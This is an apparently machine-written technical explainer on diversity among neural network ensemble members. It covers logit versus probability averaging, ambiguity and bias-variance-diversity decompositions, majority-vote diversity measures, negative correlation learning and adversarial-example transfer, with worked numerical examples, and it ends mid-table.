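# Diversity among ensemble members: gradients, logits and features

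## Ensembles and the places where their members can differ

An ensemble combines the outputs of several trained models that work on the same task into one prediction, usually by averaging or voting. Each model is called a member. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines ensemble learning as combining several models' predictions to improve predictive performance. The practice is older than modern neural networks. Random forests, for example, combine many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data.

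An ensemble improves on a single model when its members make different errors, whereas identical copies would all make the same ones. Researchers have therefore long tried to train members to differ. Two networks can give different answers, react differently to a change in the input, or reach the same answer through different internal computations. A method that produces one of these differences may not produce the others. Researchers have tested such methods mainly on image classifiers, many of them small, and the findings may not carry over to other kinds of model.

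### From an input to its gradient

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. Successive layers transform these into other lists of numbers, called features, which the network uses to make its final prediction. In *DICE*, Rame and Cord (2021) take the features from just before the last layer, where ResNet-32, the small network they use most, has 64 of them.

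The last layer computes weighted sums of the features and so produces one raw score for each class, the logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. Training then scores the prediction with a loss, usually the cross-entropy $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the true class is the first and 2.41 if it is the third.

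The same path also runs backwards. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015), an early study of ensembles of deep networks, works out how the true class's probability responds to each logit. The derivative is $p_y(1 - p_y)$ for the true class's own logit and $-p_y\,p_k$ for the logit of any other class $k$. Dividing by $-p_y$ gives the derivative of the loss: $p_y - 1$ for the true class and simply $p_k$ for every other. In the example with the first class correct, that is −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09: the loss falls if the first logit rises or either of the others drops. The chain rule carries these numbers back through the layers to the pixels. There they become the input gradient $\nabla_x \ell$, a list of 3,072 numbers that says how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Its direction, also called its phase, marks the change that raises the loss fastest, and its length says how fast.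 (Training itself relies on another gradient, which holds the image fixed and varies the network's weights.)

### Averaging probabilities and averaging logits

An ensemble can average its members' outputs at two points on this path. Probability averaging applies the softmax in every member and then takes the mean. Logit averaging takes the mean of the logits first and applies the softmax once. Since the softmax exponentiates, a sum of logits becomes a product of probabilities, so logit averaging amounts to a geometric mean of the members' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, liken probability averaging to a logical OR, because a class keeps a fair score if any member gives it a high probability. Logit averaging is closer to an AND, because a near-zero probability from one member sharply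 lowers the ensemble's score for that class.

Razafindralambo and colleagues illustrate the difference between averaging probabilities and averaging logits with a two-class example. One member assigns the right class a probability of 0.9, and the other assigns it 0.01. Averaging probabilities gives the right class 0.455, for a loss of 0.79, while averaging logits gives it 0.23, for a loss of 1.46. Both losses are lower than the members' average loss of 2.36, and the paper proves that neither rule can do worse than that average on any input. A rule that takes the lower of the two probabilities for each class and rescales has no such guarantee, and its loss here is 2.40.

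Which of the two works better depends on the data. The same researchers tested ensembles of ten networks with a continuous range of averaging rules, where a setting of 0 gives the geometric mean and 1 the arithmetic mean. The best setting was between 0.3 and 0.5 for images of skin lesions, between 0.6 and 1 for film reviews, and between 1.2 and 1.6, outside the guaranteed range, for CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. In *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data*, Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham found no significant difference in accuracy on balanced datasets. Logit averaging did better on long-tailed datasets, where a few classes supply most of the examples, provided the training loss also corrected for the imbalance. Members that work on different kinds of input may be a special case. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026)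 reports that logit averaging did better at every ensemble size from two to eight on CREMA-D, a set of audiovisual clips of acted emotions.

The effect on confidence is more consistent. In *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues switched a five-member CIFAR-10 ensemble from averaging probabilities to averaging logits. Accuracy held steady, but average confidence rose from 89.43% to 96.17%. Large logits dominate a mean, so one very confident member can outweigh several less confident ones. The ensemble was already overconfident, and its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, grew from 3.03% to 7.40%. For underconfident models, the same switch reduced the error. Averaging probabilities tends to lower confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) found that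 the pooled forecast of 30 networks was less confident than the networks themselves, which improves calibration only if the networks were overconfident.

The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging logits also matters when the average is part of the training loss. *Why M Heads are Better than One* reports that members trained jointly on their averaged probabilities did worse than both ordinary ensembles and members trained on averaged logits, and attributes this to less stable gradients. *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (2019), a later study of joint training, averages logits. A finding about an ensemble's prediction under one averaging rule may therefore not hold under the other.

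### The standard deep ensemble

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the usual baseline. The method separately trains several copies of one network design (five by default), each from different random weights and on the full training set in its own random order, then averages their probabilities. It does not explicitly reward differences between members. In the paper's experiments, bagging, an older technique that trains each member on a random resample of the data, made the results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks generally do better with more data.

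Random starting weights and random data order supply a fair amount of variety, but the accuracy gains shrink as the ensemble grows. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Rame and Cord, who average logits, a single ResNet-32 classified 71.28% of test images correctly. Two independent networks reached 75.01%, five reached 77.82% and ten reached 78.59%. Doubling the ensemble from five to ten added less than one percentage point and doubled the computation for every prediction.

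A diversity regulariser is an attempt to get more out of the same number of members. It adds a term to the training loss, which in the general form that Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, use for differences in predictions looks like this, with a positive $\lambda$ favouring difference:

$$L = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell\big(f_m(x), y\big) \;-\; \lambda\, D(f_1, \dots, f_M)$$

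The first part is the members' average loss, which is all that a standard deep ensemble minimises. $D$ measures how much the members differ on the input, and $\lambda$ sets how much the average loss can rise in exchange for a given increase in that difference. $D$ can compare the members' output logits or probabilities, their intermediate features, or their input gradients. In each case, the members no longer train independently, because each one's loss depends on the others.

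### Attacks and their transfer

Much of the interest in diversity comes from security. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term after finding that hardly visible changes to a photograph could make a network label it an ostrich. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, blamed the networks' largely linear behaviour and offered a fast attack that needs the input gradient only once:

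$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell\big)$$

Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its design, training data and any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs.

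A black-box attacker can train a substitute model, attack it, and try the result on the real target. Transferability is how often this works. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST handwritten digits. The smallest changes that fooled the first network on every test digit fooled the second on only 5.9% of them. When the researchers enlarged the changes to a fixed size, the figure rose to 43%, compared with less than 3% for random noise of that size. Transferability is a problem for ensembles because an attack that transfers from one member to the rest also defeats their average.

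Adversarial training, the best-known defence, repeatedly generates adversarial examples during training and adds them, with their correct labels, to the training data. NIST counts it among the few defences that have remained effective, but notes that it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Researchers judge such defences by robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

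The Lipschitz constant limits how much a small change to the input can change the output. It is the smallest number $L$ for which $\|f(x+r) - f(x)\| \le L\,\|r\|$ holds for every input $x$ and every change $r$. For a smooth function with a single output, it also bounds the length of the input gradient. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the constant by multiplying the bounds of the separate layers. A small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one is inconclusive because the true constant may be much smaller.

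### Diversity in logits, in features and in gradients

In an appendix to their paper, Rame and Cord group the methods that explicitly encourage diversity under three headings. "Diversity in logits" covers methods that compare the members' predictions, including probabilities. Some of them push the members' errors towards negative correlation. Another, adaptive diversity promoting, targets only the probabilities of the classes other than the top one, to preserve the members' accuracy. "Diversity in features" covers methods that increase a distance between the members' internal representations or reduce the information they share, including Rame and Cord's own method, DICE. "Diversity in gradients" covers methods that make the members' input gradients point in different directions, chiefly to defend against attacks. Abe and colleagues mention the weights as another place to intervene.

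Ensemble members can agree at one of these levels and differ at another, as a simple example with two inputs shows. Suppose one member computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the other $g(x_1, x_2) = x_2$, with a positive output standing for one class and a negative output for the other. At the point (1, 1) both output 1, but their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. Lowering $x_1$ by 1.5 takes $f$ to −0.5 and leaves $g$ at 1. The average is 0.25, so the ensemble still predicts the right class, whereas two copies of $f$ would predict the wrong one. An attacker who can lower both inputs by 1.5 still defeats both members. If the two inputs are equal in every training example, $f$ and $g$ agree on all the training data, and a regulariser that compares their predictions would measure no difference between them.

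Two members can also have different outputs but the same gradient. With $f = x_1$ and $g = x_1 + 1$, the outputs at (1, 1) are 1 and 2, and both gradients are (1, 0), so any change to the input changes both outputs by the same amount. Whether the gradients match depends on which quantity one differentiates. If the outputs are logits for the positive class, against a fixed logit of 0 for the other, the probabilities of the positive class are 0.73 and 0.88. When the positive class is the true one, the gradients of the loss point the same way but have lengths of 0.27 and 0.12.

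Two networks can have different features and still compute the same function. Suppose a small network has two hidden units, $h_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, and the output $2h_1 + 3h_2$. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match. At the point (1, 2), the first has the features (1, 2) and the second has (2, 1), but both output 8 and have the gradient (2, 3). They also agree at every other point. A regulariser that increased the plain distance between feature lists would treat this pair as diverse. Adding a constant to every feature of one network and correcting for it in the last layer would also increase the distance. Rame and Cord tried such distances and report that they lowered accuracy. Members with equal features can also make different predictions, because their last layers can differ.

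A method may act on one level while its designers want a difference on another. DICE acts on features, but it is meant to make members "predict the same thing, but for different reasons" and so make their mistakes on different images. Gradient methods can also affect other levels. Rame and Cord quote a finding from that literature that classifiers with diverging gradient directions come to rely on distinct sets of features and are slightly less accurate on unaltered images. A change in the quantity that a regulariser targets is therefore weak evidence of the intended difference, which has to be measured separately. For DICE, Rame and Cord did this on validation images held out from training, dividing the number of errors that only one of two members made by the number that both made.

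## Why disagreement can lower an ensemble's error

Counting shared and unshared errors is only a rough test of diversity. For models that predict a number, such as a price or a temperature, an exact formula gives how much the members' differences lower the ensemble's error. Much of the later theory for classifiers builds on this formula.

### The ambiguity decomposition

Suppose $M$ members predict $f_1, \dots, f_M$ for an input whose true value is $y$, and the ensemble's prediction is their mean, $\bar f$. Each member's error is its distance from the ensemble plus the ensemble's own error:

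$$f_m - y = (f_m - \bar f) + (\bar f - y)$$

Squaring the right-hand side produces two squares and a cross term, $2(f_m - \bar f)(\bar f - y)$. Averaging over the members removes the cross term, because distances from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m - \bar f)^2$$

The ensemble's squared error is the members' average squared error minus a term that *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) named the ambiguity.

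If the target is 10 and three members predict 8, 11 and 14, their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their mean prediction is 11, and their squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 7 − 6 = 1, which matches the direct calculation, (11 − 10)².

Since the ambiguity cannot be negative, the ensemble's squared error is never higher than the average squared error of its members, but it can be higher than that of the best member. For example, if the true value is 10 and the members predict 10, 11 and 15, the ensemble's mean prediction is 12 and its squared error is 4, while the first member's error is zero.

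Calculating the ambiguity does not require the target, so it can be done on unlabelled data. The members' average error on an input is always at least as large as the ambiguity, but a small ambiguity does not guarantee accuracy. For example, three members that all predict 14 have an ambiguity of zero and a squared error of 16. Krogh and Vedelsby used the ambiguity to choose training examples. They trained five networks on a simple step-shaped function, one example at a time, each time adding whichever of 800 random inputs had the largest ambiguity. Over 40 runs, these networks reached a lower error than networks that received random examples.

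### Why correlated errors limit the gain

The ambiguity decomposition describes one trained ensemble on one input. To see what happens as an ensemble grows, we can imagine training it many times, with fresh data and starting weights. A member's bias is the gap between its average prediction over these runs and the target. Its variance is the spread of its predictions around that average. The covariance of two members measures how much their predictions vary together, so it is high if both tend to predict above their own averages in the same runs.

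The variance of a mean of $M$ predictions adds up $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances and divides the total by $M^2$. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, used these quantities to break down the ensemble's expected squared error. With a noise-free target, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - y)^2\big] = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{M}\Big)\,\text{covariance}$$

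Here the bias is that of the ensemble, and the variance and covariance are averages over members and over pairs. Adding members shrinks the variance term towards zero, but the weight on the covariance grows towards one. If every member has a variance of 1, the covariance equals the correlation, and the last two terms together come to:

| Members | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
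|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.901 |

With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members removes 40% of a single member's variance, and adding 95 more removes less than 10% of it. Half of the variance remains however many members are added, and the squared bias adds to the error. The CIFAR-100 accuracies reported by Rame and Cord level off similarly, although accuracy is a different quantity from squared error.

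A large ensemble therefore gains more from lower correlation than from additional members. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* reaches the same conclusion for weighted averages and notes that the covariance disappears if the members learn from independent datasets. Splitting a fixed dataset would achieve that, though each member would have fewer training examples. Negative correlation would lower the error further, but the average correlation among $M$ members with equal variance cannot fall below $-1/(M-1)$, because the variance of their average cannot be negative. This limit is −1 for two members and −0.11 for ten.

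A similar result holds for classifiers that average their probabilities. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, quote a formula by Tumer and Ghosh for the added error, which is the error beyond what a perfect classifier would make on ambiguous inputs. If all members have the same added error, averaging multiplies it by $(1 + \delta(M-1))/M$, the same factor as in the table, where $\delta$ is the average correlation between their estimates. The derivation assumes that a member's errors on different classes are independent, which cannot be strictly true because its probabilities must add up to one. Kuncheva and Whitaker knew of no evidence on how much this matters.

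### From squared error to cross-entropy

For cross-entropy, Abe and colleagues use a more general subtraction. They define the Jensen gap as the members' average loss minus the loss of the averaged prediction:

$$\text{Jensen gap} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell(f_m, y) - \ell(\bar f, y)$$

By definition, the ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus the Jensen gap. By Jensen's inequality, this gap is never negative if the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex in the prediction. For squared error, the gap is exactly the ambiguity.

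For cross-entropy with averaged probabilities, let $p_m$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to the true class. The gap is then the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of these probabilities divided by their geometric mean:

$$\log \frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m}{\big(\prod_m p_m\big)^{1/M}}$$

This expression includes only the probability of the true class. Suppose one member gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the first class is correct, the gap is zero, even though the members disagree about the other two. Abe and colleagues say the gap is zero only when all members make the same prediction, which is too strong for cross-entropy with a single correct class. In their experiments, however, the gap correlated highly with other measures of predictive diversity.

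Because the gap depends on the true class, the same disagreement can be worth more or less. Take Razafindralambo and colleagues' two members again, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 for the first class, and change only the correct answer:

| True class | Members' average loss | Loss with averaged probabilities | Gap | Loss with averaged logits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.36 | 0.79 | 1.57 | 1.46 | 0.89 |
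| Second | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.89 |

With averaged probabilities, the gap nearly triples when the first class is the correct one. With averaged logits, it is 0.89 either way.

### What counts as diversity depends on the loss and the averaging rule

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, explain why averaged logits give a gap that does not depend on the answer. They start from the loss and derive the way of combining predictions that belongs to it, which they call the centroid combiner. It is the prediction with the smallest average loss when measured against the members' predictions:

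$$\bar q = \arg\min_{z} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell(z, q_m)$$

For squared error, the centroid combiner is the ordinary mean. For cross-entropy, it is the rescaled geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging logits. The loss in the formula is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals the cross-entropy when the target is a single class. For the Poisson loss, which suits counts, the combiner is the geometric mean without rescaling.

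In each of these cases, an exact ambiguity decomposition holds. The ensemble's loss equals the members' average loss minus $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ell(\bar q, q_m)$, their average divergence from the ensemble, which doesn't depend on the label. With cross-entropy and averaged probabilities, the ensemble's improvement over the members' average loss does depend on the label, and Wood and colleagues call it "dependency" rather than diversity. They do not claim that the centroid combiner predicts better than other rules. In the example above, averaged logits have the higher loss in one row and the lower loss in the other.

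Averaging the decomposition over many training runs leads to the paper's main result:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

Noise is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because the labels are uncertain. Diversity is the ambiguity averaged over training runs. It appears in the same equation as bias and variance, and changing the members usually changes all three. Wood and colleagues therefore object to the common goal of maximising diversity and instead describe a trade-off among bias, variance and diversity.

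If all the members come from the same kind of model and the same training procedure, diversity can at most cancel their average variance, and it doesn't reduce their bias. For squared error, diversity then equals $(1 - 1/M)$ times the difference between the members' variance and covariance. Ten members with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 have a diversity of 0.45, which leaves the variance of 0.55 shown in the table of correlations. In an experiment with California house prices, diversity cancelled almost all of the average variance of 30 decision trees of unlimited depth. The ensemble had a squared error of 0.30, of which about 0.28 was the trees' average bias.

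Combining members with different designs can also reduce bias. If one design's predictions are on average 2 too high and another's are 2 too low, each has a squared bias of 4, but the mean of their predictions has no bias. Wood and colleagues call this difference between the designs' typical predictions "disparity", and varying only the random starting weights does not create it.

### Helpful and harmful disagreement in a vote

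Many ensembles take a majority vote, and users often care only whether the answer is right or wrong. This zero-one loss is not convex, so the guarantee behind the Jensen gap no longer applies, and the ensemble can do worse than its average member.

Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, illustrate this with three members that each classify six of ten inputs correctly. They list all 28 ways the correct answers can overlap, treating the members as interchangeable. The table shows the best and worst cases, the case of identical members, and the result expected if errors are independent.

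| Overlap | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 40% |
| Identical members | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 60% |
| Independent errors | 2.16 | 4.32 | 2.88 | 0.64 | 64.8% |
| Best case | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% |

The three members always cast 18 correct votes in total across the ten inputs, and the ensemble classifies an input correctly when at least two members do. Identical members would give an accuracy of 60%. In the best case, exactly two members are correct on each of nine inputs, and accuracy is 90%. In the worst case, all three are correct on four inputs and only one is correct on each of the other six, so accuracy is 40%. Both ensembles are more diverse than one with identical members, but disagreement raises accuracy by 30 percentage points in the first and lowers it by 20 in the second.

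For two classes, Wood and colleagues give a formula that separates the two effects. Good diversity is the share of members that the majority outvotes on inputs where the majority is right, and bad diversity is the same share where the majority is wrong. Both are averages over all inputs, with zero for any input that does not qualify:

$$\text{majority error} = \text{average member error} - \text{good diversity} + \text{bad diversity}$$

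In the best case, one of the three members disagrees with the other two on nine of the ten inputs, and the majority is right each time. Good diversity is 0.3 and bad diversity is 0, so the majority error is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. In the worst case, one member disagrees on six of the ten inputs, and the majority is wrong each time. Bad diversity is then 0.2 and the error is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Independent errors produce good diversity of 0.144 and bad diversity of 0.096, so the error is 0.4 − 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.352. Wood and colleagues also prove that for right-or-wrong loss, the effect of disagreement depends on the label however the members are combined.

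Of the 28 possible overlaps, 12 give higher accuracy than independent errors would, 11 leave accuracy at 60%, and five reduce it. Nobody knows how often each overlap would occur in practice.

Comparing members in pairs does not show which pattern an ensemble has. In three of the 28 cases, any two members are both right on four inputs, both wrong on two, and split on the remaining four. A measure that uses only pairs must give these ensembles the same score, yet their majority accuracies are 40%, 60% and 80%. Majority accuracy depends on how the errors of all three members overlap, which pairwise counts do not record.

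### Does more diversity mean less error?

For squared error, the ambiguity decomposition implies that more ambiguity lowers the ensemble's error if and only if the members' average error rises by less than the ambiguity does. The following sets of predictions all have a target of 10.

| Predictions | Average member error | Ambiguity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 11, 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 5, 11, 17 | 25 | 24 | 1 |
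| 5, 11, 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 8, 9, 13 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0 |

The second row has four times the ambiguity of the first but no lower ensemble error. The third row has even more ambiguity and a higher error. The last row has less ambiguity than the first, but its ensemble prediction is perfect because the members' own errors fell by more than the ambiguity did.

Krogh and Vedelsby stated the condition in their original paper and tried to exploit it. They trained five networks on 200 examples and withheld a different set from each, hoping that the extra disagreement would outweigh the loss of training data. Withholding 40 examples per network produced about the same ensemble error as withholding none, and in other setups the error sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The harm to the members can also exceed the gain in diversity, as Abe and colleagues found for large image classifiers.

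Diversity alone is a poor basis for comparing ensembles. Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small neural networks on the MNIST digits, using networks with either 20 or 100 hidden units. The smaller networks were considerably more diverse, but the larger ones made the better ensemble because their average bias and variance were lower. When only the number of members changed, the squared correlation between diversity and the ensemble's improvement over its average member was above 0.99 for both sizes. When the researchers instead varied the depth of the trees in an ensemble of ten decision trees, the squared correlation fell to about 0.59, because changing the depth also changes the trees' bias and variance.

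Kuncheva and Whitaker had earlier tested ten measures of diversity, all calculated from which members classify which inputs correctly. One of them, Yule's $Q$, compares two members at a time. If $a$ is the number of inputs that both get right, $d$ the number that both get wrong, and $b$ and $c$ the numbers that only one gets right, then

$$Q = \frac{ad - bc}{ad + bc}$$

$Q$ is zero on average when members' errors are independent, 1 when members are identical, and negative when they tend to fail on different inputs. In the three ensembles with identical pairwise counts, $Q$ is 1/3 for every pair.

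The measures did very well on artificial data. The researchers generated records of right and wrong answers for three, five or nine imaginary members with the same accuracy and about the same $Q$ for every pair. All ten measures had rank correlations of at least 0.93, ignoring the sign, with the majority vote's gain over the best member. (A rank correlation compares two orderings, and 1 means that they are identical.)

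The link between diversity and majority accuracy weakened when dependence could vary between pairs of members. Kuncheva and Whitaker listed all 563 possible ensembles of three members that each classify 18 of 30 inputs correctly. The rank correlation between the diversity measures and majority accuracy fell to between 0.51 and 0.74. Differences in member accuracy cannot explain the drop, because every member was 60% accurate. The researchers attribute it to unequal dependence between pairs. Equal dependence is not sufficient either, as the ensembles with 40%, 60% and 80% accuracy show. Once diversity passed a certain threshold on any of the measures, however, the ensemble was always more accurate than its individual members.

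Real classifiers showed the weakest link between diversity and accuracy. One experiment tested 14,700 ensembles, each of which split ten measurements from breast tissue samples among three simple classifiers. The correlations between the diversity measures and the majority vote's gain over the best member ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 in absolute value, too low to be useful for prediction. In experiments with nine-member ensembles on two other datasets, the average correlations between diversity and accuracy were 0.08 to 0.30. Kuncheva and Whitaker suggest that the gains in the breast tissue experiment may have been too small for the measures to detect. They add that methods such as boosting, which trains each new member to focus on its predecessors' mistakes, might show a stronger link.

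A few correlations were much stronger. For ensembles of small neural networks classifying speech sounds, majority-vote accuracy had a correlation of −0.95 with the double-fault measure, which is the share of inputs that two members both get wrong. But this measure also falls when the members become more accurate, so it does not isolate diversity. Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten measures with ten ways of combining members and found a reasonable correlation only for double fault and one other measure, which did not surprise them because both are indirectly connected to accuracy.

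A diversity measure can ignore accuracy. The entropy measure, for example, is highest when the members split as evenly as possible between right and wrong. An ensemble with two members that are always right and one that is always wrong therefore gets the maximum score, and its majority is always right. An ensemble with two members that are always wrong and one that is always right gets the same score, but its majority is always wrong.

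Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that the general case for diverse members was sound but that measuring diversity usefully remained an unsolved problem. Durrant and Lim (2020), in *A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, had more success by building a diversity measure into a statistical model. They used the correlation between members' errors to set the spread of a Pólya–Eggenberger distribution, which can describe the number of correct votes when the votes are not independent. In extensive experiments, the model predicted majority-vote accuracy very well for different kinds of classifier. The distribution also requires the probability that a single vote is correct, so the prediction depends on the members' accuracy as well as their diversity.

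## Diversity in predictions and logits

The measures discussed so far describe ensembles that have finished training. Methods that act on predictions use similar measures as diversity regularisers.

### Negative correlation learning

An early method of this kind suits networks that predict a number. *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (Liu and Yao, 1999) trains all the networks together and adds a penalty to each one's error. The aim goes beyond uncorrelated errors: negative correlation should make the networks specialise and compensate for one another. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, write the loss of member $m$ as

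$$e_m = \tfrac{1}{2}(f_m - y)^2 + \lambda\,p_m, \qquad p_m = (f_m - \bar f)\sum_{j \ne m}(f_j - \bar f)$$

The penalty $p_m$ multiplies a member's distance from the ensemble's prediction by the summed distances of all the other members. Distances from a mean add up to zero, so that sum is always $-(f_m - \bar f)$, and the penalty simplifies to

$$p_m = -(f_m - \bar f)^2$$

Each member therefore earns a reward for its squared distance from the ensemble. Averaged over the members, the reward is the ambiguity.

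The strength $\lambda$ decides whose error a member corrects. The training update follows the gradient

$$(f_m - y) - \lambda(f_m - \bar f) = (1-\lambda)(f_m - y) + \lambda(\bar f - y)$$

which mixes the member's own error with the ensemble's. In the earlier example, with a target of 10 and predictions of 8, 11 and 14, the members receive these gradients:

| $\lambda$ | Member predicting 8 | Member predicting 11 | Member predicting 14 |
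|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A positive gradient lowers the prediction. At $\lambda = 0$ the members train independently, and the first member's prediction moves up towards the target. At $\lambda = 1$ it moves down, away from the target, because the ensemble's mean of 11 is too high. The loss at $\lambda = 1$ doesn't require any member to be accurate by itself, and the ensemble trains like one large network whose last step is an average.

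The original derivation mistakenly treats $\bar f$ as a constant when differentiating, then relies on the deviations from $\bar f$ summing to zero, which is true of deviations from the mean but not from an arbitrary constant. Brown and colleagues show that correct differentiation gives the same update, with $\lambda = 2\gamma(1 - 1/M)$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on the penalty.

They also derive an upper limit for $\lambda$. Raising $f_m$ by 1 raises $\bar f$ by $1/M$, so the gradient changes by $1 - \lambda(1 - 1/M)$. This change must be positive for training to have a minimum, so $\lambda$ must be less than $M/(M-1)$, which is 2 for two members and 1.11 for ten. The ambiguity decomposition suggests a stricter limit of $\lambda = 1$. The members' average squared error minus $\lambda$ times the ambiguity equals the ensemble's error minus $(\lambda - 1)$ times the ambiguity. Above $\lambda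 = 1$, members could lower this total indefinitely by moving apart around a fixed mean. In the experiments of Brown and colleagues, test error fell almost steadily as the penalty grew, then rose sharply once the networks' weights diverged. The stricter limit held in most cases but not all.

Negative correlation learning worked best with large ensembles of very simple networks. On a chemical dataset of 6,912 compounds, 12 networks with six hidden units each reached a squared error of 0.587. The same number of independently trained networks reached 0.769, and a Gaussian process, the best method in an earlier study of the data, reached 0.601. The best $\lambda$ was about 0.92. On Boston house prices, however, both bagging and boosting did significantly better than negative correlation learning. Its advantage over independent training also shrank with more hidden units per network, which suggests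 it may help deep networks less.

### From numbers to classes

Liu and Yao had already tried the method on a classification task. *Simultaneous training of negatively correlated neural networks in an ensemble* (1999) tests it on credit card assessment as well as on a time series. For cross-entropy, the natural substitute for the ambiguity is the Jensen gap. Subtracting $\lambda$ times the gap from the members' average loss gives

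$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell(f_m, y) + \lambda\,\ell(\bar f, y)$$

so $\lambda$ again slides between independent members and one joint model. *Generalized Negative Correlation Learning for Deep Ensembling* (2020) proposes a loss for deep ensembles that covers the same range. The paper also points out an awkward fact about powerful networks. Once every member has zero training loss, the members agree on the training data, and forcing them to differ there can only worsen the fit. Its case for doing so anyway is that zero training loss rarely means zero loss on new data.

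Results with deep networks have been mixed. Rame and Cord describe a 2018 application of negative correlation to deep ensembles that aimed to improve calibration and had no impact on accuracy. In *Deep Negative Correlation Classification*, Zhang et al. split the loss into each member's accuracy and its correlation with the ensemble, and report that this works well even when the members share a backbone.

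### Measures of disagreement between classifiers

A classifier outputs a list of probabilities, and there are several ways to compare such lists. The simplest looks only at the true class $y$ and takes the variance of the members' probabilities for it:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(p_{m,y} - \bar p_y)^2$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence uses every class. It subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy of their averaged prediction:

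$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero for a completely certain prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. The divergence is large when each member is sure of its answer but their average is not. Pairwise Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares members directly, without going through the average:

$$\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\sum_k p_{i,k}\log\frac{p_{i,k}}{p_{j,k}}$$

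The table applies all three to pairs of members, with the first class as the true one.

| Predictions of the two members | True-class variance | Jensen–Shannon | Pairwise KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.198 | 0.50 | 3.02 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.0001, 0.9999) | 0.202 | 0.53 | 5.13 |

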